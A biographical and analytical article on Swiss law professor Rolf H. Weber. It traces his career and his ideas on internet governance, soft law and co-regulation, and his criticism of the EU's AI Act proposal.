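# Rolf H. Weber's career from internet law to AI governance

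## Education, university posts and legal practice

Rolf H. Weber (born 1951) is a Swiss lawyer and professor emeritus of the University of Zurich, where he held a chair in civil, business and European law from 1995 to 2016. He spent much of his time in that chair on the regulation of the internet, and from about 2020 he applied the ideas he had developed there to artificial intelligence (AI).

### Training and the academic ranks

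Weber took his first law degree at the University of Zurich in 1975 and clerked until 1977 at the District Court of Uster, a town near Zurich, according to Legal Anthology's *Rolf H. Weber, Editor and Author*, the fullest of the biographies. He joined the bar of the Canton of Zurich in 1978, completed his doctorate in 1979 and spent 1980/81 at Harvard Law School as a visiting scholar. He practised law in Zurich from 1982, and in 1985 and 1986 he also lectured at the universities of St. Gallen and Berne while he finished his habilitation.

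The habilitation, which has no real counterpart in the English-speaking world, is a second major thesis, after the doctorate, that qualifies a scholar to teach independently at a German-speaking university. Whoever completes it receives the *venia legendi*, the licence to teach, and becomes a *Privatdozent*, or private lecturer. The licence does not come with a chair. Weber received his from the University of Zurich in 1986, according to the university's *Rolf H. Weber, Professor of Private, Economic and European Law*, a résumé from about 2010. Until 2017 the licence was not permanent, and the university periodically checked whether its private lecturers still met the requirements, according to its *Habilitations*.

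In 1992 Weber became a titular professor (*Titularprofessor*). Legal Anthology translates this as "part-time professor", which suggests a salaried job. But under the University of Zurich's guide to professorial ranks, *Professurenkategorien*, the appointment gives only the right to use the title of professor for six years at a time, without employment. The guide is based on legislation from 1998 and later, so it doesn't establish the terms of his 1992 appointment, but its definition is consistent with his being a partner in a law firm throughout those years.

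In 1995, nine years after his habilitation, Weber reached the much higher rank of ordinary professor (*ordentlicher Professor*). An ordinary professor normally has permanent employment, holds a chair (a professorship that the university includes in its long-term planning), and is responsible for research and teaching in a whole field. Candidates have to show a record in both research and teaching, and the Kanton Zürich's *Universitätsordnung der Universität Zürich* (1998), the ordinance that governs the university, lists the habilitation as one way of showing it.

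He gave up the chair in 2016, and the University of Zurich's *Rolf H. Weber* now lists him as professor emeritus. Many other profiles are out of date. The University of Hong Kong's *Rolf H. Weber*, the page of the Blockchain Center at the University of Zurich, and a University of Hong Kong profile that was still online in March 2026 all present him as a serving professor of international business law. Texts from after 2016 that give him that title are using an old biography.

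### What he taught and what he built in Zurich

English-language sources translate the German title of Weber's chair, *Privat-, Wirtschafts- und Europarecht*, as "civil, business and European law", "private, economic and European law" or "civil, commercial and European law". His actual subjects were more specific than the title. A website for the University of Zurich's 175th anniversary lists the *Lehrstuhl von Prof. Dr. Rolf H. Weber* under commercial and business law, with two subjects: information technology and internet law, and competition law. Legal Anthology adds international business, financial and trade law.

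Weber added internet law to this list later. Legal Anthology's *Ius communicandi*, a commentary on an essay in his honour, describes information and communications law as important in his career "mainly during the past 15 years", which suggests a start around the turn of the century. This fits with his founding of the Center for Information and Communication Law (ZIK, from its German initials) in 1998. Its successor is the Center for Information Technology, Society and Law (ITSL), which he co-founded and has co-directed since 2015, according to The Legal 500's *Rolf Weber*, a CV supplied by his law firm.

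His other university posts also concerned finance and technology. In 2013 the university set up a research priority programme on financial market regulation. Legal Anthology describes Weber as a member of its steering committee and The Legal 500 as its co-director, and he may well have been both. He also co-directed the Blockchain Center, although no source dates that post. The résumé from about 2010 also lists him as founder and director of a European Law Institute at the university and, separately, as honorary director of the European Institute in Zurich (the Europa Institut). OnlineInfo.ch's *Weber Rolf H* (2026), an extract from commercial-register data, shows him still on the Europa Institut's board in June 2026. The extract dates the entry to 2025, but he was on the board well before then, so the year probably reflects a filing rather than the start of the role.

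Weber sat on the steering committee of Zurich's master's course in international economic law from 1996, and he helped to start a Master of Advanced Studies in International Organisations, which took its first students in 2008. From 2005 he was the law faculty's delegate for international relations.

### Visiting posts

Legal Anthology lists visiting professorships at the University of Strasbourg, the University of Leuven and LUISS University in Rome, all without dates. The sources give more detail about Hong Kong, but they conflict. Legal Anthology, in about 2016, describes Weber as a "permanent visiting professor" at the University of Hong Kong. OGEL's *Prof. Dr. Rolf H. Weber*, a short profile, gives only 2000 and 2004. The Zurich résumé adds 2006/07 and lists his subjects there: financial market law, the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), information technology law and e-commerce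 law. According to the University of Hong Kong's own profile, he taught there until 2013 and has returned occasionally as a speaker, including at a 2017 symposium on the future of privacy.

Most of this is less contradictory than it looks. The lists of single years come from profiles that probably predate the later visits, and the host university is the best authority on when the teaching stopped. "Permanent" is harder to reconcile with an end date of 2013. The word most likely describes a standing invitation that had already lapsed in practice when Legal Anthology published the biography.

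### The law practice

Weber continued to practise law after taking his university chair in 1995. He worked at the Zurich firm Wiederkehr Forster as an attorney from 1982 to 1984 and as a partner from 1985 to 1995, and The Legal 500 lists him as an attorney and consultant at Bratschi from 1995 onwards. A colleague's CV, The Legal 500's *Urs Wickihalder*, records that Wiederkehr Forster still existed in 2002 and describes it as "today Bratschi Wiederkehr & Buob". The two names therefore probably belong to one line of firms, within which Weber moved from partner to consultant in 1995, a role he could combine with a full professorship.

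As of June 2026 he was still "of counsel" at Bratschi, a title for a senior lawyer who advises a firm without being a partner. His fields there are international banking, antitrust, company law, information technology, the internet, blockchain and media, almost the same as his academic ones. *Rolf H. Weber*, his entry in the Best Lawyers directory of recommended lawyers, lists him as its "Lawyer of the Year" in Zurich for telecommunications law in 2012 and 2016, and for media law in 2020.

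In recent years Weber has also worked on settling disputes outside the courts. He acts as an arbitrator, and The Legal 500 lists him as an ombudsman for financial services disputes at the Swiss Arbitration Centre. Since 2023 he has sat on the board of the Institution for IT and Data Dispute Resolution (ITDR), an association that offers arbitration, mediation and expert opinions to companies in disputes over, for example, a failed software project. ITDR's *Konfliktlösung im IT- und Datenschutz-Bereich* (2023) argues for these alternatives on the grounds that lawsuits are often slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that a vital project may fail before a court rules.

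### The stock exchange's appeals body

One of Weber's longest outside roles was at the Appeals Board of SIX, the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange. Swiss exchanges write and enforce many of their own rules. A company that wants to sell its shares to the public applies to one body of the exchange for a listing, and another body can later remove the shares or suspend a trader. Because these decisions can have serious consequences, Article 37 of the Swiss Financial Market Infrastructure Act (*Finanzmarktinfrastrukturgesetz*, 2015) requires every trading venue to appoint an independent appeal body. An earlier stock exchange act imposed a similar duty.

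SIX Exchange Regulation's *Rules for the Appeals Board of the SIX trading venues* (2020) provide for three regular and three alternate members, with experience in the courts, in securities trading or in capital market law. The SIX Group's directors elect them for six years, with the prior approval of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor. SIX may not give them instructions. A company refused a listing has 20 trading days to appeal. Three members then examine the facts and the law afresh and decide by majority in private. In most kinds of case, the losing party can then take the case to a court of arbitration.

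Weber was already vice-chairman of SIX's Independent Appeals Board in February 2009, when SIX confirmed him in office until the end of 2014 (Mondo Visione, *SIX Group Appoints New Members To Independent Appeals Board*, 2009). The chairman at the time was a former president of the canton's highest court. Weber later became chairman, according to The Legal 500 and Best Lawyers, but neither gives a year, and the University of Zurich's emeritus page lists him only as a member. The profiles mix past and present posts, so it is uncertain whether he still chairs the board.

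The system at SIX is closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation, the term SIX uses. In co-regulation, the parties concerned write the rules, or help to write them, and the state recognises or supervises them. At SIX, a private body writes the rules, a statute fixes the safeguards and a public authority approves the judges. Through his role there, Weber knew from the inside how such a system handles a complaint well before he wrote about rules for AI.

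### Trade disputes, blockchain and internet forums

Legal Anthology also places Weber on the WTO's list of panellists. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules and talks fail, the WTO sets up a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case. Its secretariat keeps a list of qualified candidates whom member governments have proposed. Being on the list does not mean that someone has decided a dispute, and Legal Anthology mentions no case in which Weber sat. He regularly judged at the moot court on WTO law organised by ELSA, the European Law Students' Association, where student teams argue an invented trade dispute.

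Weber advised the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member executive, as an outside expert on data processing and data security, and on the DLT Act, which adapted existing federal laws to blockchain. Blockchain, also called distributed ledger technology (DLT), is a way of keeping one shared record on many computers. The Legal 500 gives no dates for either assignment, but parliament passed the DLT Act in 2020, so he must have advised on drafting it before then. He has also been on the board of the Swiss Blockchain Federation, an association of companies, public bodies and researchers that promotes Switzerland as a place for blockchain business. The profiles that list both roles don't mention that the government wanted advice on regulating an industry, while the federation exists to help that industry grow.

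Weber's posts in internet governance began in 2008, when he joined the steering committees of two young organisations as vice-chair. The Global Internet Governance Academic Network (GigaNet) is an association of scholars who study how the internet is run, and it holds a yearly research symposium. The European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG) is a yearly open meeting where officials, companies, campaigners, engineers and academics discuss internet policy as equals. Neither organisation can make binding decisions. From 2009 Weber also belonged to the high-level panel of advisers of the Global Alliance for Information and Communication Technologies and Development (GAID), a United Nations initiative on the use of digital technology in poorer countries. Legal Anthology still listed all three roles in about 2016 and gives no end dates.

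EuroDIG follows the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, civil society and academics all help shape the rules. Weber knew this model as a participant as well as a scholar, which makes his sympathy for it in his later writing easier to understand.

### Editorial work and the volumes in his honour

Weber has edited two book series in Zurich, the EIZ series of the Europa Institut since 1992 and the ZIK series of his own information law centre since 1998. (The English résumé calls him their "publisher", presumably a translation of the German *Herausgeber*, which usually means the editor of a series.) He also served as an editor of Legal Anthology, an online collection of legal texts with commentary, so its biography of him is not an independent source. Both that biography and the Zurich résumé list him on the editorial boards of several Swiss and international legal periodicals,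 without naming them.

German-speaking academics honour a senior colleague with a *Festschrift*, a book of essays by friends, colleagues and former students. Weber has received two. The first, *Kommunikation*, marked his sixtieth birthday in 2011. Edited by Rolf Sethe, Andreas Heinemann, Reto M. Hilty, Peter Nobel and Roger Zäch, it runs to nearly 1,000 pages in four parts, on individuals and businesses, markets, states and media. Berger (2012), reviewing it for the Swiss journal *sic!*, judged the combination of breadth, depth and volume in Weber's work to be probably unique in Switzerland. Reviews of such books tend to be kind, but the range of the essays, from employment contracts to Chinese internet censorship, supports the point about breadth.

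Some contributors discussed Weber's own views. The lawyer Brigitta Kratz, writing on fibre-optic networks, considered his call for a single regulatory authority across sectors. She acknowledged its advantages but doubted that Switzerland needed one, and suggested that the existing authorities might converge instead. Simon Osterwalder built on Weber's earlier doubts about the rule requiring network operators to carry certain television channels. Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote on multistakeholder internet governance, and Daniel Thürer, a Zurich professor of international law, cited Weber for the view that phenomena such as internet governance force lawyers to rethink the traditional functions of international law. In her tribute, Christine Kaufmann compared Weber to the Bauhaus painters he admires and called him a legal artist in colour.

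Former members of his staff produced the second volume, *Recht und Wandel* ("Law and Change"; Grosz and Grünewald, 2016), in the year he left the chair. Its 383 pages include a chapter by Lennart Chrobak and Dominic Oertly that summarises Weber's contributions to information and internet law. In September 2021, the university held a public celebration of his work in its main hall. The programme (Europa Institut an der Universität Zürich, *Öffentliche Festveranstaltung zu Ehren von Prof. Dr. Rolf H. Weber*, 2021) lists tributes from the dean of the law faculty and from Nobel and Zäch. The German information lawyer Thomas Hoeren gave the main lecture on Weber and NFTs, the blockchain certificates of ownership that collectors were then buying for digital art.

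## Books and ideas on regulating the internet

The essays in Weber's honour cover many subjects because his own books do. His list of publications (*Publikationsliste*) on the University of Zurich's website runs to September 2023 and contains about 70 monographs, many co-written. They include works on broadcasting, energy, insurance and food law, and a history of a Jewish family business in Leipzig. Only some are about the internet, but he drew on those most when he began to write about AI.

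### From property and contracts to regulation

Weber's doctoral thesis (1979) was about the associations that flat owners form to run a shared building, and how far Swiss and German law let them arrange their affairs by contract. His habilitation thesis was probably *Wirtschaftsregulierung in wettbewerbspolitischen Ausnahmebereichen* (roughly "economic regulation in sectors where competition policy makes exceptions"). The list doesn't label it as the thesis, but it came out in 1986, the year he received his licence to teach. The book compares how Switzerland and the United States regulated transport, communications and energy. In 1987, before the World Wide Web existed, he published an essay on the uses and limits of self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules, in a volume on accounting and auditing recommendations.

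He also wrote part of the standard reference literature on Swiss contract law. These legal commentaries explain what each article of a statute means and how the courts apply it. For the Berner Kommentar, Weber covered Articles 68–96 of the Code of Obligations, which set out whether a debtor must perform in person, and where, when and in what currency. The first edition appeared in 1983 and the second in 2005. He covered the next group of articles, on the consequences of a debtor's failure to perform, in 2000 and again with Susan Emmenegger in 2020. For the Basler Kommentar he wrote on the contract of mandate, under which one person looks after another's affairs, as a lawyer does for a client. That text went through six editions between 1992 and 2015.

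### The books on technology and the internet

Weber worked on telecommunications and the media before he turned to the internet. He published a book on the change from monopoly to competition in communications markets in 1994 and an article on the protection of domain names in 1996. Several practical books followed, including one on the year 2000 computer bug (1998) and one on e-commerce (2001). *Regulatory Models for the Online World* (2002), his first monograph with an English title, dealt with the general problem of regulating online life. Two later books were narrower. *IT-Sicherheit und Recht* ("IT security and law", 2006), written with Annette Willi, covered the legal side of computer security. *Internet of Things: Legal Perspectives* (2010), written with Romana Weber, covered everyday objects that exchange data over a network.

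The central work of this period is *Shaping Internet Governance*, which Weber wrote with the collaboration of Mirina Grosz and Romana Weber. It appeared in Zurich in 2009 and with Springer in 2010. According to the publisher's description (2010), the book starts from the premise that no treaty structure exists for the internet and that self-regulation alone is not enough. The information lawyer Thomas Hoeren, in his review for the journal *sic!* (2010), considered the core of the book to be its philosophical chapter, where Weber discusses a social contract for the internet community. The rest of the book examines whether the bodies that run the internet are legitimate, open and accountable, and then covers specific problems such as scarce network addresses, human rights and the digital divide.

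*Realizing a New Global Cyberspace Framework* (2014) is more theoretical. It surveys the main models of internet regulation and argues that people tend to regard rules as legitimate when they have helped to write them and find that the rules meet their needs. *Internet Governance at the Point of No Return* (2021), Weber's most recent general book on the subject, repeats much of that survey in shorter form.

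In the 2021 book, Weber examines several theories of regulation and finds each inadequate. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, had argued that software design ("code") controls what people can do online as effectively as a statute does. Weber replies that code may ignore individual rights and that other code can get round it, so the law must find ways to regulate code. "Polycentric" regulation, in which many communities each make rules for their own area, suits the variety of the internet but produces rules that don't fit together. A third model, "experimentalist" governance, sets open-ended goals and revises them based on experience. Weber considers it open to manipulation and too unpredictable for people who need to know what the law is.

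Since no theory suffices, Weber relies instead on general principles (legitimacy, participation, transparency and accountability) and on existing concepts in international law. One is due diligence, the duty to act with proper care, which in environmental law obliges a state to prevent harm to its neighbours. By analogy, a state should prevent disruption of the communication channels that other countries use. Another is the idea of shared spaces, such as the high seas and outer space. States agreed on the rules for those spaces in treaties, but the internet has no general treaty, a weakness in the analogy that Weber does not fully address.

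Weber uses the phrase "point of no return" in the title optimistically, to mean that international cooperation on the internet has gone too far to be abandoned. He could hardly imagine that the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly open meeting on the subject, would end when its mandate ran out in 2025. But he admits that the forum makes no decisions and that no procedure exists for turning its ideas into negotiations.

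### Four questions and three kinds of rule

In much of this work, Weber asks who may make the rules, in whose interest, by what mechanisms, and for what purposes. He repeats these questions in the 2021 article *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* and traces them to the chapter on legitimacy in *Shaping Internet Governance*. Within a democracy they have familiar answers, because a constitution sets out who legislates and how, and voters can remove legislators who serve the wrong interests. No constitution does this for the internet, where engineers, companies and officials all make rules, and a rule made in one country can affect users in every other.

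The third question, about mechanisms, leads to the distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules made by states, such as treaties and statutes. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and industry rules that no authority can enforce as law. In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber describes hard law as fully legitimate, top-down, stable but inflexible, and enforceable, and soft law as partially legitimate, bottom-up, easily adapted and only partly enforceable. He thinks the border between them is disappearing, mainly because soft rules are becoming firmer. This is plausible for technical standards, which a company may have to meet before anyone will buy its product, but less so for general statements of ethics.

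Co-regulation combines private rules with state supervision, an approach Weber knew from the Swiss stock exchange. He recommends it where soft law has gaps, or where some basic rules are too important to leave to private actors. He cites the financial markets, the media and the internet as fields where approval by a public authority has made sense.

The multistakeholder model, which EuroDIG follows, concerns who takes part in making rules, whereas co-regulation concerns how private rules relate to the state. A United Nations working group gave the model its standard definition in 2005, although the International Labour Organization had long brought governments, employers and workers together. Weber favours the model, but he writes in his 2021 book that it is not a value in itself or a single solution for every case. Someone still has to decide which groups count as stakeholders and how to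 choose their representatives, and to stop large companies or influential campaign groups from taking over.

Weber prefers it partly because of how the alternative, negotiating treaties between governments, has worked in practice. In December 2012 the member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, met in Dubai to revise their telecommunications treaty. They disagreed over the meaning of "security", among other things, and did not reach unanimous agreement. Civil society had been invited for the first time, yet the delegates discussed many important motions behind closed doors. Weber thinks the episode shows how poorly treaty negotiation works when governments disagree about the internet itself. He makes one exception, for the Council of Europe's convention in the related field of cybercrime, which many countries outside Europe have also joined, though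 he considers parts of it out of date.

### The case for soft law, and its costs

Weber argues for soft law on the grounds that the people who build and use a technology understand it, so their rules are likely to match how it works and meet a real need. They can also change those rules without waiting for a parliament, and they are more likely to accept rules they negotiated themselves. A technical standard or an industry code can apply wherever people adopt it, while a statute normally applies only in the country that passed it. *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* therefore concludes that hard law is not necessarily better, and that the state could step in only where private actors fail to find a suitable solution.

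The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the community of engineers that writes the internet's technical standards, is his best example. It has no formal members, anyone may join its discussions, and it publishes its documents, mailing lists and minutes. It works by "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement and software shown to work. The internet runs on its standards even though nobody is legally obliged to follow them.

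Weber concedes several weaknesses:

- **Poor transparency.** Private rules are not always open to inspection, and some of the groups they affect may have no part in writing them.
- **Free riders.** Some participants spend time and money on writing the rules, and others enjoy the benefits without contributing.
- **Thin democratic legitimacy.** No electorate has chosen the people who write the rules.
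- **Weak enforcement.** Someone who breaks a private rule may suffer no sanction at all.

The first weakness is more serious than Weber acknowledges. He argues that people accept soft law because they help make it. If some of the people concerned are absent, his argument applies only to those who took part. A code that suits the companies that drafted it may be quick to produce, informed by expertise and widely followed, but still serve their customers badly.

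Weber's treatment of the IETF has a similar problem. He says it needs no strict accountability regime because it is open and its recommendations are not binding like laws. But manufacturers have little real choice about following the internet's basic standards, since equipment that ignored them could not connect to anyone else's. Earlier in the same book, Weber himself warns that private standards bodies may exercise unchecked authority. The IETF's openness is a good answer to that worry as far as transparency goes, but his own definition of accountability requires more than transparency.

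### Domain names as a worked example

Under that definition, an accountable body gives timely information about what it does, has standards others can judge it by, and faces sanctions if it falls short. The need for accountability grows with a body's power and independence. Where nobody can control an organisation while it works, Weber considers it crucial to control its mandate beforehand and its results afterwards.

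He applies these ideas at greatest length to the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Someone must coordinate the system so that two owners cannot hold the same name. This is the job of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private organisation that the US government oversaw for many years.

In March 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it intended to hand over its role in coordinating the internet's domain name system to the "global multistakeholder community". A group of 30 people from 13 communities coordinated the plan, which drew 157 public comments, 65% of them giving full or qualified support. The handover took effect in 2016. Weber regards this as the point at which the community of internet users and organisations took over coordination of the system from a single country.

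On the question of whose interest ICANN should serve, a 2009 agreement with the US government committed it to the public interest and not just to one set of stakeholders. Getting the public to take part has been difficult. ICANN once let internet users elect part of its board, but gave up the experiment because so few voted. Weber doubts that this was right, because ICANN never tried encouraging more people to vote. An official review in 2020 still found that public participation had stagnated. The other two questions, about mechanisms and purposes, are easier to answer. The mechanisms are ICANN's own bylaws, open meetings and public consultations. The main purposes, which Washington made conditions of the handover, are to keep the system secure, stable and open.

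ICANN does well on information, the first element of accountability. It publishes a great deal, and outside teams have reviewed its transparency and accountability three times. The second team complained of "review fatigue", and the third produced a report of almost 350 pages. ICANN has had more trouble with standards. In 2010, the first team found that it had no agreed definition or measure of accountability, even though it considered accountability important.

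Sanctions are the weakest element. In 2010 people who objected to an ICANN board decision could go to an ombudsman, ask for reconsideration or turn to an independent review panel. A working group of the first review team pointed out that none of these routes led to an independent body with binding authority over the board, but the full team rejected its attempt to challenge ICANN on the point. Weber sides with the working group, arguing that the board should not be the final judge of its own disputes and that a court-like body is indispensable. The third review team examined the independent review process in 2020 but made no specific recommendations, which he found unconvincing. His position is consistent with his experience on the stock exchange's appeals board.

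Weber judges that internet bodies have made more progress on transparency and accountability than on participation and legitimacy. He proposes strengthening the multistakeholder model, and at the end of the 2021 book he calls for more co-regulation, in which public and private actors make rules together.

### Hoeren's reservation

In his review of *Shaping Internet Governance*, Hoeren called the book one of the best overviews of the subject he had ever read and praised its balanced treatment of the literature. He was hardly a distant critic, since eleven years later he gave the main lecture at the university's celebration of Weber's work. In the review, he also cautioned that people in a multicultural world find it hard to agree on general values for the internet, and that Weber relies on human rights and on procedural values such as transparency and open access to the debate. Hoeren accepted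 that nobody at the time had more to offer, but said that many questions about the content of internet values remained unsolved.

The later work only partly answers this point. By 2021 Weber had added the concepts from international law and insisted that the core of the rule of law, human rights and democracy is not negotiable online. His four questions still work best as a test of how a body makes its rules. They help less when the participants have all had a fair hearing and still disagree about what the rules are for, as the governments in Dubai did.

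## First work on AI and his criticism of the EU proposal

Weber came to AI through finance. The earliest title on his publication list about software that advises people or makes decisions about them is probably "Regulierung von Robo-Advice" (2016), written with Rainer Baisch. It concerns programs that give investment advice in place of a human adviser. In early 2019 he asked in the magazine *Schweizer Monat* whether machines may make decisions about people. That November, still writing for the internet governance community, he published an article on ethical values and legal rules for automated platforms in a special issue of a computer law journal for the Internet Governance Forum's meeting in Berlin.

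### The two articles of 2020

In 2020 Weber published two longer studies. One, "Automatisierte Entscheidungen: Perspektive Grundrechte" ("Automated decisions: the perspective of fundamental rights"), appeared in SZW, a Swiss journal of business and financial market law. In the same issue, Thouvenin and Früh's *Automatisierte Entscheidungen* (2020) covered private law, and Braun Binder's *Automatisierte Entscheidungen* (2020) covered data protection and public administration. Braun Binder found that a planned Swiss rule letting people request human review of certain automated official decisions would go no further than their existing right to be heard.

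Weber's own contribution dealt with human dignity, fundamental freedoms and the rule of law, judging by how he cites it in *Künstliche Intelligenz: Regulatorische Überlegungen zum "Wie" und "Was"* (2022), a later article on AI rules for Switzerland. It also seems to have covered predictive policing, the use of statistics to forecast where and when crimes are likely.

He wrote the second study, "Regulierung von Algorithmen in der EU und in der Schweiz" ("Regulating algorithms in the EU and Switzerland"), with the lawyer Simon Henseler for EuZ, a Zurich journal of European law. Henseler had also helped Thouvenin and Früh with their research at ITSL, the centre Weber co-directed. The 2022 article cites the EuZ study for the distinction between older algorithms, which follow fixed rules, and self-learning ones, which find statistical patterns in data. It also cites the study for the view that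 a company should disclose the basic assumptions of its algorithm but not the algorithm itself, and for the observation that EU law on transparency was more developed than Swiss law.

The EuZ study covered data protection, transparency and discrimination. A year later, Weber used the same three topics to assess the law on AI in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, his fullest statement on the subject in English.

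### Why he wanted co-regulation for AI

Weber begins the 2021 article by asking who should write the rules. He says multilateral treaties do not suit a framework for AI because the technology changes too quickly for an inflexible instrument and because existing treaties contain too narrow a set of rights for the values at stake. He wants the multistakeholder model to play a larger part instead, with co-regulation where soft law falls short, and says experience with the internet has shown co-regulation to be particularly suitable.

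Weber acknowledges that the multistakeholder model needs someone to match the right groups to each problem, organise the flow of information between them and stop different networks from making conflicting rules. He does not specify in the article who should carry out these tasks for AI.

The comparison with the internet also has a weakness that Weber does not discuss. Equipment makers have little choice but to follow the internet's standards, whereas a company that ignores a code on fair algorithms can still sell a product that works just as well and may be cheaper to make. The success of the internet's engineers is therefore limited evidence of what voluntary rules can achieve with AI.

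### Non-discrimination, transparency and data protection

Nearly every national constitution prohibits discrimination, usually in broad terms that cover both direct and indirect forms. Weber considers indirect discrimination difficult because a criterion can look neutral and still affect some people more than others. He gives no concrete case, but one example would be a lender's program that scores applicants by postcode when members of an ethnic minority live mainly in postcodes with low scores. The program would put them at a disadvantage even though it never uses ethnicity, and even if nobody intended that result.

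Another problem is that constitutional rules against discrimination usually bind only the state. An applicant could rely on them against a public authority but not against a bank or a private employer, unless the country's law extends fundamental rights to private relationships. Some countries have separate statutes on discrimination at work or in insurance, but many do not. Weber therefore wants the right to equal treatment to include a duty to look for unjust bias and reduce it throughout the life of an AI system. He also lists relevant soft law, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the published commitments of Google and Microsoft, but does not examine whether the companies kept those commitments.

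Weber finds that soft law is clearer about transparency than treaties and constitutions, which mention the principle only in part. He also cites a binding law, a 2019 EU regulation that requires online platforms to tell their business users the main factors that determine search rankings and whether payment can improve a ranking. The platforms need not disclose their algorithms. Weber thinks more information is not always better, because people often fail to read or understand it, and too much confuses them. He would rather have soft law make explanations easier to understand.

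He also distinguishes between explaining one decision, such as why a bank refused a loan, and explaining the general rules by which a model works. The general explanation is more useful for detecting discrimination, because bias often shows only across many decisions.

Data protection is the most developed of the three areas. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits certain fully automated decisions, with exceptions, and gives people a right to information about how their data is used. Organisations must also assess the impact of their data processing in advance if it could pose substantial risks to people. According to Weber, such assessments become harder as AI systems process ever more data for ever more purposes, and the law does not cover some systems, including certain forms of predictive policing, because they use no personal data.

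These findings only partly fit his preference for soft law. Soft law does best on transparency, where he can cite many guidelines, but the strongest protection he describes is in the GDPR, which is hard law with heavy fines. In the 2022 article, he says data protection rules are already so advanced that the remaining task is mostly to apply them.

### His objections to the Commission's proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI regulation on 21 April 2021, and Weber submitted his article less than three months later. The proposal was horizontal, with one set of rules for all sectors. *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (Müller, 2022) describes how it sorted AI systems by risk. It banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. High-risk systems, such as those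 used in education, employment or policing, had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and security. Chatbots had to make clear that users were dealing with a machine. Most other systems faced no new duties, although the Commission wanted to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for them. Companies that broke the rules risked fines of up to 6% of their yearly turnover.

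Weber objected mainly to over-regulation. He thought a purely risk-based model was prone to it and cited the proposal's length as evidence. In 2022 he added that more than 100 pages of detailed rules would be hard to apply and enforce. He also feared they would leave companies too little room to innovate.

Length is weak evidence for this, because a long text can still require little of most companies. Müller, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, pointed out that providers of high-risk systems would mostly assess their own compliance. Outside certifiers had a role in only one high-risk area, biometric identification, and the proposal gave people affected by AI systems no rights of their own.

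Weber also objected that a ban may outlast the risk behind it, since later technology might make a prohibited system safe. In 2022 he wrote that a ban is justified only where no precaution can reduce the danger enough, because a ban removes the product from the market. This is a good argument where the danger is a technical fault, such as a face recognition system that often misidentifies people. It is much weaker for social scoring, where the objection is to the purpose and a more accurate system might be worse. Weber does not reject all bans, and he mentions social scoring and mass surveillance as candidates.

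Weber was surprised that the proposal contained no express rule against discrimination, and cited *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues, 2021), a study of where Swiss law needed to change. This criticism is in tension with his complaint about over-regulation, since he was asking for another binding rule. But it fits the rest of his article, in which non-discrimination is the first principle he tests.

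His last main objection was that the proposal left little room for co-regulation. It provided for codes of conduct only for systems outside the high-risk category, and a company that followed one would still have to meet all its general duties. But Weber overlooks the proposal's provisions on technical standards. According to Müller, the Commission could ask standards organisations to write these for high-risk systems, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply with the law. This is close to what Weber means by co-regulation.

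He names three alternatives to the risk-based model without developing any of them:

- A rights-based law, similar to the GDPR, would give individuals claims they could enforce.
- A damages-based law would make those responsible pay for the harm that AI causes.
- A cost–benefit approach would place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

None of these would necessarily mean less regulation. The GDPR is also long and detailed, and companies complain about it for much the same reasons Weber gives here. A damages-based law could be shorter, but it would help people only after they had been harmed, and they might struggle to prove how an opaque system had caused the harm.

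### The Council of Europe's study

The best evidence against relying on soft law comes from the December 2020 feasibility study by the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which Weber praises. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU that then had 47 member states, set up the committee in September 2019 to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. For the study, the committee examined the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its experts reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI.

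CAHAI concluded that ethics guidelines can usefully influence public decisions but cannot replace binding rules. It found that existing human rights law already applies to AI, but that the law has gaps in both substance and procedure. It set out several options for filling them, including a new treaty and non-binding instruments.

In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Weber reports the finding on guidelines accurately and calls the study excellent. He emphasises that it considers hard and soft law together, preferably within co-regulation. This fits his general position, since he never argued that guidelines alone would be enough, but it is harder to reconcile with his statements that treaties do not suit AI and that soft law is often more suitable.

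In the 2022 article, Weber welcomes the committee's idea of a framework convention, a treaty that sets general obligations and leaves states considerable freedom in how to meet them. This partly resolves the difficulty, since he seems to object to detailed treaties more than to treaties as such. The Council of Europe adopted a convention of this kind in 2024.

### The Act as adopted, and its delay

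The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Weber does not appear to have published an assessment of the final text, but his publication list stops before that date. The last title about AI on the list is from January 2022.

Others shared Weber's concern about over-regulation. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) discusses how guidelines, standards and codes could bring the Act closer to a genuinely risk-based approach, and how laws for individual sectors could prevent inconsistency and over-regulation. Unlike Weber, who questioned whether the risk-based model was the right one, Ebers wants to improve it.

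The final Act bans more practices than the proposal did. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the bans to the unacceptable risk these practices pose to EU values, a justification that could still hold if the technology improved. Article 112 of the Act partly meets Weber's objection by requiring the Commission to consider each year whether the list of bans needs amending. The Act still contains no general rule against discrimination, but Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This is close to the duty Weber had proposed, though it covers only high-risk systems.

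The largest change concerns co-regulation. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. A code of practice sets out how providers of these models can comply, and the Austrian media and telecommunications regulator RTR describes such codes as a form of co-regulation. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). When the Commission published it in July 2025, the technology industry association CCIA still called the burden on providers disproportionate.

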